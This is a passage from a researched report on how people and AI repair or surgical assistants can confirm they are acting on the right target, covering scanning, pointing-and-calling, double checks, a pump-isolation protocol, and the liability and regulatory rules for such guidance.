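- a is the chance that the right target passes.

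The chance that a target is wrong even though it passed is then

P(wrong | pass) = pb / (pb + (1 − p)a)

The top of the fraction counts the wrong targets that pass, and the bottom counts everything that passes.

Suppose a technician goes to the wrong one of two similar machines 1% of the time, and the right machine passes the check 99% of the time. If the wrong machine also passes 99% of the time, the formula gives the chance of being at the wrong machine after a pass as 0.0099/(0.0099 + 0.9801), which is still 1%, so the technician has learned nothing. If the wrong machine passes only 5% of the time, the chance falls to 0.0005/(0.0005 + 0.9801), or about one in 2,000. A check is diagnostic when the wrong machine is much less likely to pass it (b) than the right one (a).

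People who do a job every day get a good sense of how often a check passes on the right object (a), because most of what they check is right. They get little sense of how often it passes on the wrong object (b). An experienced mechanic, for example, has heard many pins click into the correct hole but has rarely tried one in the wrong hole. To learn b, somebody has to try the check on the wrong object on purpose, for instance by putting a pin in the wrong hole of a safely supported aircraft and listening for a click.

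### Two checks that share a source

A second check adds a lot only if it fails for different reasons than the first. If each check lets 5% of wrong machines through and their misses are independent, only 0.25% of wrong machines pass both, and the remaining risk is about one in 39,000.

Suppose both checks compare the machine with the same work order. In 4 of every 100 cases where the technician is at the wrong machine, the order names that machine by mistake. Both checks pass in those four cases, however carefully people do them. Inattention causes a miss in one more case per 100, and the second check catches nearly all of those. The second check takes as long as the first but lowers the risk only from one in 2,000 to about one in 2,400. Likewise, if four people confirm the side of an operation from copies of one booking, their checks won't catch an error in that booking.

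### Scanned tags and barcodes

With scanning, software checks for an exact match instead of a person comparing two labels. In hospitals, a nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug, and software compares both with the prescription. Two pumps that look identical in a photo have different tags, so a scan can tell them apart.

The best-known test is *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration* (2010), from a teaching hospital that was introducing bedside scanning together with electronic medication records. Observers watched nurses give 14,041 doses. Excluding doses given early or late, they counted errors in 11.5% of doses on units without scanning and 6.8% on units with it. Potentially harmful errors fell from 3.1% to 1.6%. The comparison wasn't randomised, and the counts include many errors besides the wrong patient or drug. Errors in copying out prescriptions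 fell from 6.1% to zero, presumably because staff no longer had to copy them, so removing a step where errors start may be better than checking for them afterwards.

Barcode scanning works best when staff can't skip it. *Study shows efficacy of bar code usage* reports that in a hospital pharmacy, two arrangements that required staff to scan every dose cut the dispensing errors that scanning could address by 93–96%. A third arrangement without that requirement cut these errors by 60%, but the potentially harmful ones became 2.4 times as common. A review of the wider evidence, *Bar code technology and medication administration error* (Young, Slebodnik and Sands, 2010), found mixed results and no clear reduction in errors.

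Nurses often have to work around barcode scanners. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, found 15 kinds of workaround at five American hospitals. Staff stuck copies of patients' barcodes on doorjambs, carts and their own belt rings, often because the wristband was wet, chewed or missing. Some scanned a patient at the bedside while the computer that showed the alarm was in the corridor. Nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of medications. *“I know I shouldn't but …” the inevitable tension of using workarounds* (2025) describes nurses who still identified patients from memory or by bed number.

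*Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2018) reports workarounds in 66% of 5,793 administrations in Dutch hospitals. The odds of an error were about three times as high when a workaround occurred. Busy shifts may explain some of that link, since they produce both shortcuts and errors. Omitted doses made up 78% of the errors, so the study is better evidence about omissions than about wrong targets.

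Designers of repair assistants should expect the same behaviour. If an assistant accepts any photo of a tag, a technician can photograph all the tags in the morning and use the photos all day. A single continuous shot showing the tag and the user's hand on the part would be harder to fake, but it wouldn't help if the tag were on the wrong pump. Checking tags may slow work less than people assume. Barakat and Franklin (2020) compared two British wards in *An Evaluation of the Impact of Barcode Patient and Medication Scanning* and found that drug rounds took no longer with scanning than without it.

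### Read-back that names a feature

A read-back catches misheard words, but a user can reply "closing the left valve" with a hand on either valve. To confirm the target, the reply has to include a detail that the user can learn only by looking at the object, that the system hasn't mentioned, and that differs between the candidates. The last four digits of a serial number would work, but "the one with the yellow hose" would not if both candidates have yellow hoses.

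The closest evidence comes from checklists. *Independent Double Checks*, an article from the American medication-safety organisation ISMP, summarises a simulation in which a second nurse had to spot that a drug was about to go to the wrong patient. Nurses caught 15% of these errors with a checklist that didn't prompt them to verify the patient's identifiers, and 80% with one that did. With the same 1% starting risk and 99% pass rate, the formula gives a remaining risk of about 0.86% for the first checklist and 0.2% for the second.

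People can look at an identifier and miss that it's wrong. *Opioid Room of Horrors* (2025) reported that only 60% of hospital staff in its simulation noticed that the name on a wristband didn't match the electronic record. An assistant that asks "Does the plate end in 7314?" makes this kind of mistake more likely, because the user can say yes after a glance. Asking "What are the last four digits?" forces them to read the plate.

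### Pointing and calling aloud

Railway workers in Japan point at a signal or switch and call out its state before they act on it. MHLW, the Japanese labour ministry, teaches the full form in a safety guide for care homes. The worker looks at the object, stretches out an arm to point at it and says its name. The hand then goes up beside the ear while the worker considers whether it is really right, and comes down towards the object with a call of "yoshi!" ("good!"). The guide gives the results of a 1994 experiment at Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute that counted wrong button presses:

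| What people did before pressing | Wrong presses |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.38% |
| Called only | 1.0% |
| Pointed only | 0.75% |
| Pointed and called | 0.38% |

Calling alone left 42% of the errors and pointing alone left 32%. If the two worked independently, doing both would leave about 13%, or errors on 0.32% of presses. The measured figure is close to that, so they seem to help in mostly different ways. *Human error prevention effect of point and call check* (Shigemori, Sato and colleagues, 2013) tested five explanations, including that pointing draws the eyes to the object faster and that the routine strengthens memory. According to *The effect of independent double check on prevention of human error* (Masuda, Nakamura and colleagues, 2018), trainers still use the results of *Laboratory experiment for verifying the effectiveness of “finger-pointing and call”* (Haga, Akatsuka and Shiroto,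 1996).

In the student thesis *タイムプレッシャーが指差呼称の効果と行動変容に及ぼす影響*, Kajita (2017) found that pointing and calling still reduced errors in a matching task under time pressure. But in a second experiment, people under pressure rushed the gestures and seem to have paid little attention to the pointing itself. Takahashi and Haga note in *指差呼称が記憶成績に及ぼす効果* that plant workers also point and call when they read the work order. Earlier experiments dealt with looking at the controls and hadn't supported this use.

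Button-pressing errors are mostly slips, so pointing and calling should lower the error rate in rows of look-alike switches. It should do little about a wrong belief unless the worker reads the name from the object itself, because someone who believes that pump A is pump B will point at it, call "pump B, good!" and carry on. An assistant with a camera and microphone could make the method more useful by checking the object the user points at against the name they call before they act, though nobody seems to have tested this.

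### Tests that fail on the wrong object

Before touching the wires behind a socket, an electrician should confirm that they are dead by trying a voltage tester on a source known to be live, then on the wires, then on the live source again. The first and last steps guard against a broken tester, which would show zero on a live wire. The test examines the wires the electrician is about to touch, so unlike any method based on names, it catches a wrong breaker whether the cause was a bad label, an old drawing, a misheard word or an AI model's mistake.

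A dead test can still mislead. If a timer had already switched the socket off, the wires test dead whichever breaker the electrician opened, and may become live an hour later. The electrician can guard against this by checking that the socket is live before opening the breaker. Similarly, a kitchen tap that stops when a valve is closed is evidence of the right valve only if the water was running beforehand.

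Spinal surgeons use X-rays to confirm that they have the right vertebra. Feeling for landmarks through the skin is unreliable, according to *Unusual spine anatomy contributing to wrong level spine surgery*, so surgeons place a needle beside the spine, take an X-ray and count the vertebrae from one they can recognise. In the chest region, though, they may need several X-ray frames to count upwards, and can lose count between them. In the lower neck, the shoulders can hide the bones. *Radiograms Obtained during Anterior Cervical Decompression and Fusion Can Mislead Surgeons* describes a case in which the X-rays misled the surgeons even though the view was unobstructed and the patient had no unusual anatomy. *The utility of preoperative computed tomography-guided screw marking in thoracic spine surgery* cites an estimate that about half of spine surgeons take part in at least one wrong-level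 operation in their careers.

Some patients have six vertebrae in the lower back instead of five, so the third one counted down from the ribs isn't the third one counted up from the pelvis. A surgeon who makes the same wrong assumption on the planning scan and in the operating room will get the same wrong answer both times. One solution is to put a small marker screw in the correct vertebra before the operation, under CT guidance, so that the surgeon looks for the screw instead of counting. *Anatomical Variations That Can Lead to Spine Surgery at the Wrong Level* also describes a second time-out, in which the whole team confirms the level marked on the X-ray before continuing.

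### A second person

Asking a colleague to look is probably the most common safeguard, but trials suggest it helps less than people expect. In *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026), 82 nurses from two children's hospitals prepared and gave medicines in simulations with planted errors. Nurses working alone caught 66.3% of the errors and pairs who checked separately caught 77.7%, so b in the formula fell from about 34% to 22%. Only nurses with at least five years' experience improved, from 63.2% alone to 82.5% in pairs. Less experienced nurses caught 73.0% alone and 67.0% in pairs, a difference that could be chance. The study also found signs of social loafing, or making less effort when someone else shares the job. Less experienced nurses caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers.

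How much a second check helps also depends on the kind of error. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) gave nurses a simulated emergency. ISMP reports that nurses working alone noticed a wrong vial 54% of the time, while pairs noticed it every time. When a dose had been wrongly calculated from the patient's weight, nurses alone noticed 9% of the time and pairs 33%. Picking up the wrong vial is a target error that anyone who reads the label can see, so a second person is well suited to catching it.

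On hospital wards, the second nurse rarely checks a dose independently. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers watched 298 nurses at a children's hospital whose rules required double checks for 3,563 of the doses. Only 36 of those doses (1.0%) had independent checks. In 92.5%, one nurse had told the other something that could influence the check, and these checks didn't reduce errors. They took 6.4 minutes each. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a nurse who had given an unchanged dose over three shifts gives one reason: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review by Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), lists others, including interruptions, heavy workloads and having no second nurse nearby. An earlier review, *Effectiveness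 of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), found too little evidence to say that two checkers work better than one in practice.

Whether the second checker can see the results of the first check seems to matter. Masuda and colleagues had students search screens of Japanese characters for four particular ones, and analysed the results of 183 students. Some searched once. Others searched twice, or had a second student repeat the search, with the first set of clicks either still marked in red or hidden. Every kind of double check missed fewer characters than a single check. When the marks were visible, one student checking twice hurried the second time and missed more than two different students did. When the marks were hidden, one student did about as well as two. Masuda and colleagues note that later inspectors in railway workshops often look at bolts that already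 have a chalk mark.

More people doing the same check can catch fewer errors. Masuda and colleagues cite an experiment on checking addressed envelopes in which groups of three or more caught fewer errors than pairs. In a task where each person checked something different, such as the label, the size or the number of items, every extra person helped. ISMP adds that two people tend to share errors caused by their surroundings, such as confusing labels, even if they check separately. For example, a second mechanic looking up into the same dark bay on the 787 could easily have picked the same unmarked hole.

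An AI assistant that chose the target and then checks the user's photo can be biased by its earlier choice. The check would be more independent if the photo went to a fresh run of the model, without the earlier dialogue, with the question "Which pump is this?" instead of "Is this pump B?" A model from another company would probably be better, because two runs of one model may misread the photo in the same way. Either check would still fail if the pump's name came from the same faulty work order.

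### Physical barriers

A barrier, such as the insert on the 787 or a connector that fits only one socket, brings b close to zero because the wrong action no longer works. ISMP therefore ranks barriers, forced stops and barcode scanning above asking a second person to check.

Some apparent barriers don't prevent work on the wrong target. A padlock on a breaker stops other people from switching the power back on, but it doesn't prevent someone from locking the wrong breaker. Someone also has to design and fit a barrier, and nobody can fit one to a patient's bile duct. Software could create weaker barriers. For example, a powered wrench might not run until it had read the tag on the right flange. That would prevent work on the wrong flange as long as the tag was correct and the technician didn't use an ordinary wrench instead.

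### When an alarm is almost always false

Suppose software that monitors operations raises an alarm for 99% of wrong sites and gives a false alarm in 1% of correct operations. If one operation in 100,000 is on the wrong site, then 100,000 operations produce about one correct alarm and 1,000 false ones. A surgeon who does 300 operations a year for 30 years would hear about 90 false alarms, with only a 9% chance of ever being about to operate on the wrong site.

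Cameras may do worse outside the laboratory. *Exploring AI-assisted cameras to assess use of contact precautions* (2026) tested a much easier task, detecting when staff stepped into a zone around a patient's bed. When nobody entered the zone, the system correctly stayed silent 95% of the time in a simulation room and 84% of the time in a real one. A wrong-site detector with a 16% false-alarm rate would give about 16,000 false alarms for each correct one. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 100,000, and confirming a rate that low would take around 300,000 correct-site operations without a false alarm.

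The original alarm is still useful. If each check takes two minutes, the 1,000 false alarms for each wrong-site operation caught take up about 33 hours of operating time, which most hospitals would gladly accept. But a surgeon who has dismissed 60 false alarms may not spend two minutes checking the 61st. An interruption is worthwhile only if the user still takes it seriously and the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the chance that it is right, exceeds the harm from stopping.

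Errors are more common earlier, so looking for them then makes an alarm more likely to be right. In the StartBox trial, about 1% of surgical bookings had a wrong or missing side. If the same 99% detector checked bookings, about half its alarms would be right, and a false alarm would lead to a phone call instead of a halted operation. An assistant should therefore interrupt mostly during paperwork, preparation and the first approach to a machine.

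Requiring a diagnostic check right before every act that can't be undone makes more sense than waiting for an alarm. The check then doesn't depend on the assistant detecting a mistake, and the user can't infer from the pause whether it suspects one. If the assistant has a specific reason for doubt, it should state it, such as "the order is for the right knee, but the scan shows damage in the left". The user can verify that in seconds, whereas "possible wrong site" leaves them to search for the problem.

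### Isolating one of two identical pumps

These results suggest a protocol for a guidance system. The user identifies the target first, from something other than the system's own information, and the system reveals its answer only afterwards. It accepts only answers that would be different for the wrong object. If the two answers disagree, neither wins, and the work stops until a third source settles it. The checks get stricter as the act gets harder to undo:

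| Act | Example | Check before it |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | Closing a valve | Point at it and name it |
| Costly to undo | Stopping a machine | Two checks that use different sources |
| Impossible to undo | Opening a pressurised pump | A physical test, then a second person who hasn't heard the answer |

Say pumps A and B stand side by side in a basement and circulate hot water through a building. Both are running, and either can carry the load alone for a while. Pump B's seal leaks, and a technician, Nadia, has to isolate the pump before opening it. Her assistant is an app on a headset with a camera, and it has the work order.

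The assistant first asks Nadia which pump needs the work and how she can tell. She crouches, finds a puddle under one of them and reads the letter painted on its casing. "B, it's dripping from the seal," she says. The assistant waits for this answer before showing her the work order, which also names B. The drip is an independent check because nobody copied it from the order. If the order had named A, she would have phoned the person who reported the leak.

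Next, the assistant asks her to put a hand on the leaking pump and read out the last four digits on its metal plate. She reads "7314", which the building's equipment register lists as pump B. Both pumps have the same model number, so asking for that would not have shown which one she was touching.

The breakers are in a room down the corridor, out of sight of the pumps. Nadia points at the one labelled B, reads the label aloud and opens it. The assistant then sends her back to the basement to say which pump has stopped. The leaking one is off, and the other is humming. This is the best check of the job, because if an electrician had swapped the two labels years ago, every name would have matched but the wrong pump would have stopped. She would have had to restart it, and the building would have lost at most a few minutes of heating. She goes back to the breaker and puts her own padlock on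 it, then returns and presses the leaking pump's start button to confirm that the pump stays off, which it does.

Nadia now has to close the valves on either side of the pump. The assistant has her run a hand along each pipe from the pump to its valve, then point to the valve and name it, rather than telling her "left" or "right". This check is enough because she can reopen a valve in seconds.

Loosening the casing bolts is different because it could release scalding water under pressure. The assistant asks what the gauge shows, and she reads 3 bar. It tells her to open the small drain tap, with the hose running to a floor drain. The gauge falls to zero and the water stops. If she had closed one of pump A's valves by mistake, the water would have kept coming. The first reading matters too, because a gauge stuck at zero would make any pump look depressurized.

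Finally, the assistant asks for a colleague. Ben, who hasn't followed the conversation, comes down, and the assistant asks him which pump is safe to open and how he knows. He tries both start controls he is allowed to use, reads the tag on the padlock, traces the closed valves and puts his hand on the leaking pump. The assistant then shows Nadia the first bolt.

The assistant mainly helps by asking for things in the right order and withholding its own answer, which colleagues on busy wards hardly ever manage. It never needs to tell two identical pumps apart in a picture.

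### What AI systems have tested so far

Some hospitals use AI for parts of this. In the largest example, Tsukazaki Hospital in Japan used software to check the patient's identity, the side and the artificial lens before eye operations. *Large-scale observational study of AI-based patient and surgical material verification system* (Tabuchi, Ishitobi and colleagues, 2024) compared 18,767 operations before the system's introduction with 18,762 after it. Five medical errors occurred in the later group, a rate of 0.027%. With so few errors, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.01% to 0.06%, so even a study this large can hardly measure a modest improvement. The study does show that a hospital can use such checks in routine surgery for years.

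A head-worn camera for catching medication errors is at an earlier stage. In *Low-cost head-mounted camera system for medication-error detection* (2026), staff wore it through eight surgical sessions at CoRSU Rehabilitation Hospital, with object-recognition software running on the device. The developers tested whether people could wear it and whether it kept working, but left its accuracy and false alarms for later study.

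The trial in which doctors saw ratings from three other language models gives some support to checking one AI against another, though those doctors were diagnosing written cases. The other parts of Nadia's protocol come from nursing, railways, surgery and electrical work. Pointing for a camera, asking the user to answer first and matching the check to how hard the act is to undo are reasonable inferences, but experiments with AI guidance haven't yet tested them on people who were about to act on the wrong thing.

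### Costs and objections

The first drawback of these checks is the time they take. The separate checks in the 2026 nursing trial added about five minutes per set of medicines, and the observed ward checks took about 107 hours per 1,000 doses. If every step of a repair needed Nadia's full routine, nobody would use the assistant. Reserving the strict checks for the few acts that justify them saves time, and ISMP gives hospitals the same advice about double checks. But somebody has to decide in advance which acts those are, and a procedure can look harmless to someone who doesn't know that a valve feeds an operating theatre.

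Users will also find ways round the protocol. A technician who has isolated the same pump 50 times will give its serial number from memory, even when standing at the wrong pump. Changing the question each time would help a little. Physical tests, such as checking that the pump stops, are more reliable because their results don't depend on the technician's memory.

An assistant that checks may also make users check less. The less experienced nurses in the 2026 trial caught fewer errors when they knew a colleague would check after them, and an app that never gets tired could encourage the same attitude more strongly. Asking the user to answer first should counter this, but someone who has committed to an answer may defend it, as the technicians at Heathrow did when they explained away the closed engine doors. So when the user and the assistant disagree, both should check a third source instead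 of arguing.

In an emergency, the assistant has to set the confirmation protocol aside. If a pipe has burst, it should help the user close the nearest valve that stops the water and identify the valve afterwards, because reopening a valve is easier than repairing water damage.

Confirming the target is hardest for a householder working alone, with no equipment register and no idea what the part is called. If the assistant asks them to identify it first, they may only guess. They can still run a tap, watch a light go out or feel a pipe cool, and the assistant should build its instructions around tests like these. If the next step is cutting into a cable and the user has no tester, the assistant should tell them to stop and get an electrician.

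## What licensing and liability rules say now

Most licensing and liability rules for this kind of work are older than AI guidance, and they apply first to the person whose hands do the work. An electrician usually has a licence or registration for at least some of the work, and a customer harmed by bad work knows whom to sue. Surgeons and aircraft mechanics work under stricter versions of the same arrangement.

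### Surgeons and hospitals

A patient who sues a surgeon for negligence has to show that the surgeon owed them a duty of care, fell below the required standard and harmed them as a result. The duty is rarely in dispute. To decide whether the surgeon met the standard, US courts compare them with a reasonably competent surgeon in the same circumstances, usually with the help of expert witnesses. English courts accept a practice that a responsible body of surgeons supports, if that support stands up to logical scrutiny. Neither test requires a perfect result, so even cutting the wrong duct isn't automatically negligent.

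Following the software's advice is no defence in itself, because the court still asks what a reasonable surgeon would have done with the same advice. In gallbladder surgery, the accepted practice is to reach the critical view of safety before cutting. A surgeon who skipped that step and cut a duct because an overlay had coloured it would have a weak defence. The case is harder when the structure is an artery hidden behind bone, because surgeons use navigation there to find what they can't see.

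Ignoring correct advice is legally safer for now. No system for gallbladder surgery has yet been shown to reduce bile duct injuries, so a patient's lawyer would struggle to argue that every competent surgeon uses one and follows it. Cahill, Duffourc and Gerke (2025), in *The AI-enhanced surgeon*, expect that using such tools will probably become part of the legal standard of care if they prove clearly beneficial to patients. A surgeon who had switched the overlay off would then need a good reason. Even today, a recording of a surgeon cutting inside an area the system had marked red would make the surgeon harder to defend.

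Cahill and colleagues also argue that surgeons don't need to understand how an algorithm reached a recommendation during an operation, but do need to know that the tool works as promised. A surgeon can hardly establish that alone. The hospital chooses the system, installs the updates and decides who trains on it, and a patient can sue the hospital for doing any of this carelessly. A hospital is also liable for its employees' negligence, so in England the defendant is usually the NHS trust. Many American surgeons are not hospital employees, so their patients may have to sue the surgeon and the hospital on separate grounds.

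A maker has a duty to warn of its product's dangers. For prescription drugs and medical devices, most US courts apply the learned intermediary doctrine, under which a maker that adequately warns the doctor need not also warn the patient. Courts reason that the doctor knows the patient and can weigh the risk. A patient who says the warning was inadequate usually has to show that a better one would have changed what the doctor did. The doctrine doesn't protect a maker whose product was badly designed or built.

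That reasoning works well for a drug with a known side effect, but less well for an overlay that is right in most patients and 5 mm out in one. A warning that the overlay "may be inaccurate" is true but doesn't help a surgeon recognise when it is wrong. Courts will have to decide whether such a warning is adequate, and the answer may depend on whether the maker could have given a more specific one, such as an estimate of the error at the target.

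### What the FDA requires from makers

Most surgical guidance systems need FDA authorisation before they can be sold in the United States. The usual route is 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on the market. A new type of device with low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which normally requires clinical evidence. TruDi took the 510(k) route, and FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) lists its clearance number.

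Equivalence is a reasonable test for a slightly better clamp, but a weaker one when the new device uses machine learning and the older one didn't. Alexander Everhart, an expert on device regulation at Washington University, told Reuters that most AI devices reach the market through equivalence, without a requirement to test them on patients. Researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices under similar rules. Some recalls are minor, so these figures don't measure injuries, but they suggest that problems the review missed are surfacing after sale.

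About 15 of the 40 scientists in the FDA's main unit for testing AI devices left or lost their jobs in early 2025, according to Reuters, and two former employees said the workload of some reviewers had nearly doubled. The US health department replied that the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to any other product and is still recruiting.

Some medical software needs no authorisation at all. In 2016 Congress exempted software that supports clinical decisions if it meets four criteria, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets:

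1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image or a signal from the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without directing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

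An overlay fails the first criterion because the FDA counts identifying structures in an image as analysing it. One of the agency's examples is software that turns a CT scan into a 3D picture of the airways to help doctors place catheters and markers that guide chest surgery. This software fails the first three criteria, the third because it gives a specific treatment directive. Software that plans an operation from scans is a device however long the surgeon has to study the plan.

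Urgency matters under the fourth criterion, mostly for software that works without images. A program that matches a patient with kidney failure to treatment guidelines can be exempt if it shows the doctor its sources and how the patient fits the guidelines. A program that reads the patient's records and sounds an alarm for a stroke can't be exempt. The FDA reasons that somebody facing an urgent task is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice, and that automation bias increases under time pressure. Until January 2026 it also counted urgency against software under the third criterion, but now it does so only under the fourth (Faruq and Deoras, 2026, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*). The change should make little difference in the operating theatre. An assistant that used only written notes to tell a surgeon what to cut next would still fail the fourth criterion,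 because the surgeon couldn't stop to read its references.

The guidance sets out the agency's current thinking and doesn't bind courts or companies. Its test, much like that of a good target check, is whether the person can tell that the software is wrong without relying on the software.

### The lawsuits over TruDi

Two lawsuits in Texas raise many of these questions. Each concerns a sinuplasty, in which a surgeon inflates a small balloon to widen the opening of a sinus. The same surgeon did both operations using the TruDi navigation system. The suits are the main public claims that AI navigation led a surgeon to the wrong place, and so far they are only allegations.

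Erin Ralph had her operation in Fort Worth in June 2022. She alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon, that a carotid artery was injured and that she had a stroke as a result. According to Reuters, her lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's own records showed he had no idea he was near the artery. Her suit, in Dallas County District Court, names Acclarent and other defendants.

Donna Fernihough had surgery in May 2023 and says she had a stroke the same day. She is suing Acclarent and several manufacturers in federal court in Fort Worth. She alleges that Acclarent wanted AI in TruDi as a marketing tool, set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology, and went ahead even though the surgeon had warned of unresolved problems. Reuters could not verify the allegations in either suit or establish whether the surgeon gave that warning.

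In August 2023, Ralph had petitioned for evidence under a Texas rule on discovery before a lawsuit (Bishop, *AI Litigation Update*). The trial judge granted the petition, but in June 2024 the appeals court ordered the judge to deny it and Ralph to pay the costs (Texas Court of Appeals, *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas*, 2024). The decision concerned her right to evidence at that stage and left open whether TruDi was at fault.

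Acclarent denies the claims and says that it distributed TruDi but didn't design or make it. Texas law generally protects a seller that didn't manufacture the product, unless, for instance, the seller took part in the design or actually knew of the defect. Fernihough's allegations about Acclarent's role in adding the AI would fit those exceptions if she can prove them. The FDA's recall record lists Acclarent under the heading "Recalling Firm/Manufacturer", which could mean that it made TruDi or only that it recalled it.

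TruDi came to market through the 510(k) process, which helps the patients in one respect. The US Supreme Court held in 2008 that premarket approval blocks many state-law claims against a device's maker, but its 1996 decision on 510(k) devices left most such claims open.

The alleged warning could help either side. If the surgeon did warn Acclarent, the company knew about the problems. But he would also have known of the danger without a warning from the company, which would weaken a claim based on inadequate warnings and raise questions about why he used the system. Acclarent also paid him more than $550,000 in consulting fees up to 2024, including at least $135,000 related to TruDi. The learned intermediary doctrine relies on the doctor's independent judgement, so a patient's lawyer would probably bring up those payments. The surgeon's lawyer told Reuters that he couldn't comment because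 of patient privacy and the litigation.

Both suits were still in progress in February 2026, when Reuters published its investigation. Protective orders in both cases keep important records private, including the surgeon's records that Ralph's lawyer described. Outsiders therefore can't yet compare the position TruDi displayed with the instrument's actual position.

### Who signs for an aircraft

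Aviation rules separate doing maintenance work from certifying it. In the EU, large commercial aircraft go to approved maintenance organisations, where mechanics without a licence can do much of the work. Only authorised certifying staff, who need a licence covering that type of work, can release the aircraft to service. Britain kept this system after leaving the EU and now runs it through its own regulator. Neither of the mechanics who pinned the 787's landing gear at Heathrow could have certified the work.

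In the United States, a mechanic certificated by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can maintain an aircraft and approve it for return to service, within the limits of the certificate. An uncertificated person may work under such a mechanic, who has to watch the work as closely as necessary and be available in person for questions. An AI assistant can advise the uncertificated person but can't be the supervising mechanic.

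Mechanics must also work from the manufacturer's current instructions or another method that the regulator accepts. An AI model's summary of the manual does not meet this requirement. A mechanic who tightens a bolt to the wrong torque figure a chatbot gave has therefore broken the rule, as has one who works on the wrong bolt because an AI assistant pointed to it.

US airlines must list the maintenance tasks that could endanger the aircraft if done badly, and someone other than the person who did the work must inspect it. EU and British rules require a way of catching errors after any task in which a mistake could directly endanger flight safety. This is normally an independent inspection by a second qualified person, though the person who did the work may reinspect it in unforeseen circumstances when nobody else is available. Putting a locking pin into a parked 787 probably meets neither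 definition, because the immediate danger is to people on the ground, so the rules probably didn't require a second person to check the wheel bay.

Regulators have only begun to write rules for AI in aviation. In November 2025 the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, proposed its first detailed requirements for trustworthy AI. They cover systems that assist people and systems that share tasks with them, and EASA plans to apply them to particular fields of aviation in a later proposal. The EU's general AI law, the AI Act, affects aviation only indirectly. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the EU must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it makes aviation rules about AI safety components. Existing aviation authorities keep their powers, and the person who signs the release is responsible for it, whatever software was used.

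### Europe's new product liability law

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, explicitly treats software as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so guidance systems already in use by then stay under the old rules. Someone injured by a defective product can claim compensation from the maker without proving carelessness, but must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them.

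Several provisions suit guided work well. If a defective overlay and a surgeon's carelessness together injure a patient, the surgeon's fault doesn't reduce what the maker owes the patient, although the maker may be able to recover part of the money from the surgeon later. A court can reduce the award if the injured person was also at fault, which is more likely for a householder who ignored a hissing pipe than for a patient under anaesthetic.

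Courts can also order a maker to disclose relevant evidence, and presume a defect if it refuses. They may also presume a defect when a claimant shows that one is likely but faces excessive technical difficulty in proving it. A maker that keeps no record of what its software told the user may find it hard to rebut the presumption.

The EU's Product Liability Directive lets people, but not companies, claim compensation for death, injury and damage to property, except property used only for work. If a defective AI assistant caused an aircraft's nose gear to fold at an EU airport, an injured co-pilot or cargo loader could claim under the directive. The airline would have to rely on its contracts or national law to recover the cost of its damaged aircraft.

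### Human oversight in the AI Act

The AI Act imposes duties before anyone is hurt. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's current text, requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret or disregard its output, and stop the system. Hospitals and other organisations that use such systems must choose overseers with the right competence, training and authority.

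Article 14 also names automation bias as something overseers should be able to stay aware of. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of this unusual choice. Awareness is a modest safeguard, since even doctors trained in AI followed planted errors. In surgery, the overseer will often also be the user and have both hands occupied, so a pedal that clears the overlay may help more than a paragraph in the manual.

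None of these duties applies to surgical systems yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them, shortly before the first would have taken effect. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields such as critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU delayed them partly because technical standards were late. By October 2026 only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had come out, and the rest were still in development (European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025)).

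Repair and maintenance assistants may escape the duties for high-risk AI. AI can count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrows that term. An explanatory passage in the regulation ties a safety function to the maker's intended purpose and excludes systems meant only to assist users or make work more convenient. On that reading, a company could avoid the rules by selling its software as a convenience, but perhaps come under them if it advertised that the same software prevents dangerous mistakes. White & Case describes a narrower exemption, for assistance whose failure creates no health or safety risk. An assistant that tells technicians which valve to close would have trouble meeting that condition. But a chatbot on a phone would probably not count as a safety component anyway, because it is not part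 of the boiler being repaired.

### A householder and a general assistant

A plumber who flooded a kitchen by closing the wrong valve would owe the customer a duty of care, and might carry insurance and have a registration to lose. A general-purpose assistant that tells a user to close the wrong valve has no licence, and nobody certifies the user's work before the water goes back on. Some places restrict what householders may do to gas pipes or wiring, but those rules govern the work and don't apply to the adviser. By contrast, the FDA treats software that recommends treatment to patients as a device, though it chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk kinds.

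The assistant company's terms of use also typically offer the service "as is", warn that answers may be wrong and tell users not to rely on them in place of professional advice. iFixit gives a similar warning about FixBot, its repair assistant. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a warning goes to a trained person who can act on it, whereas these warnings go to users who may have asked for help because they couldn't tell two valves apart.

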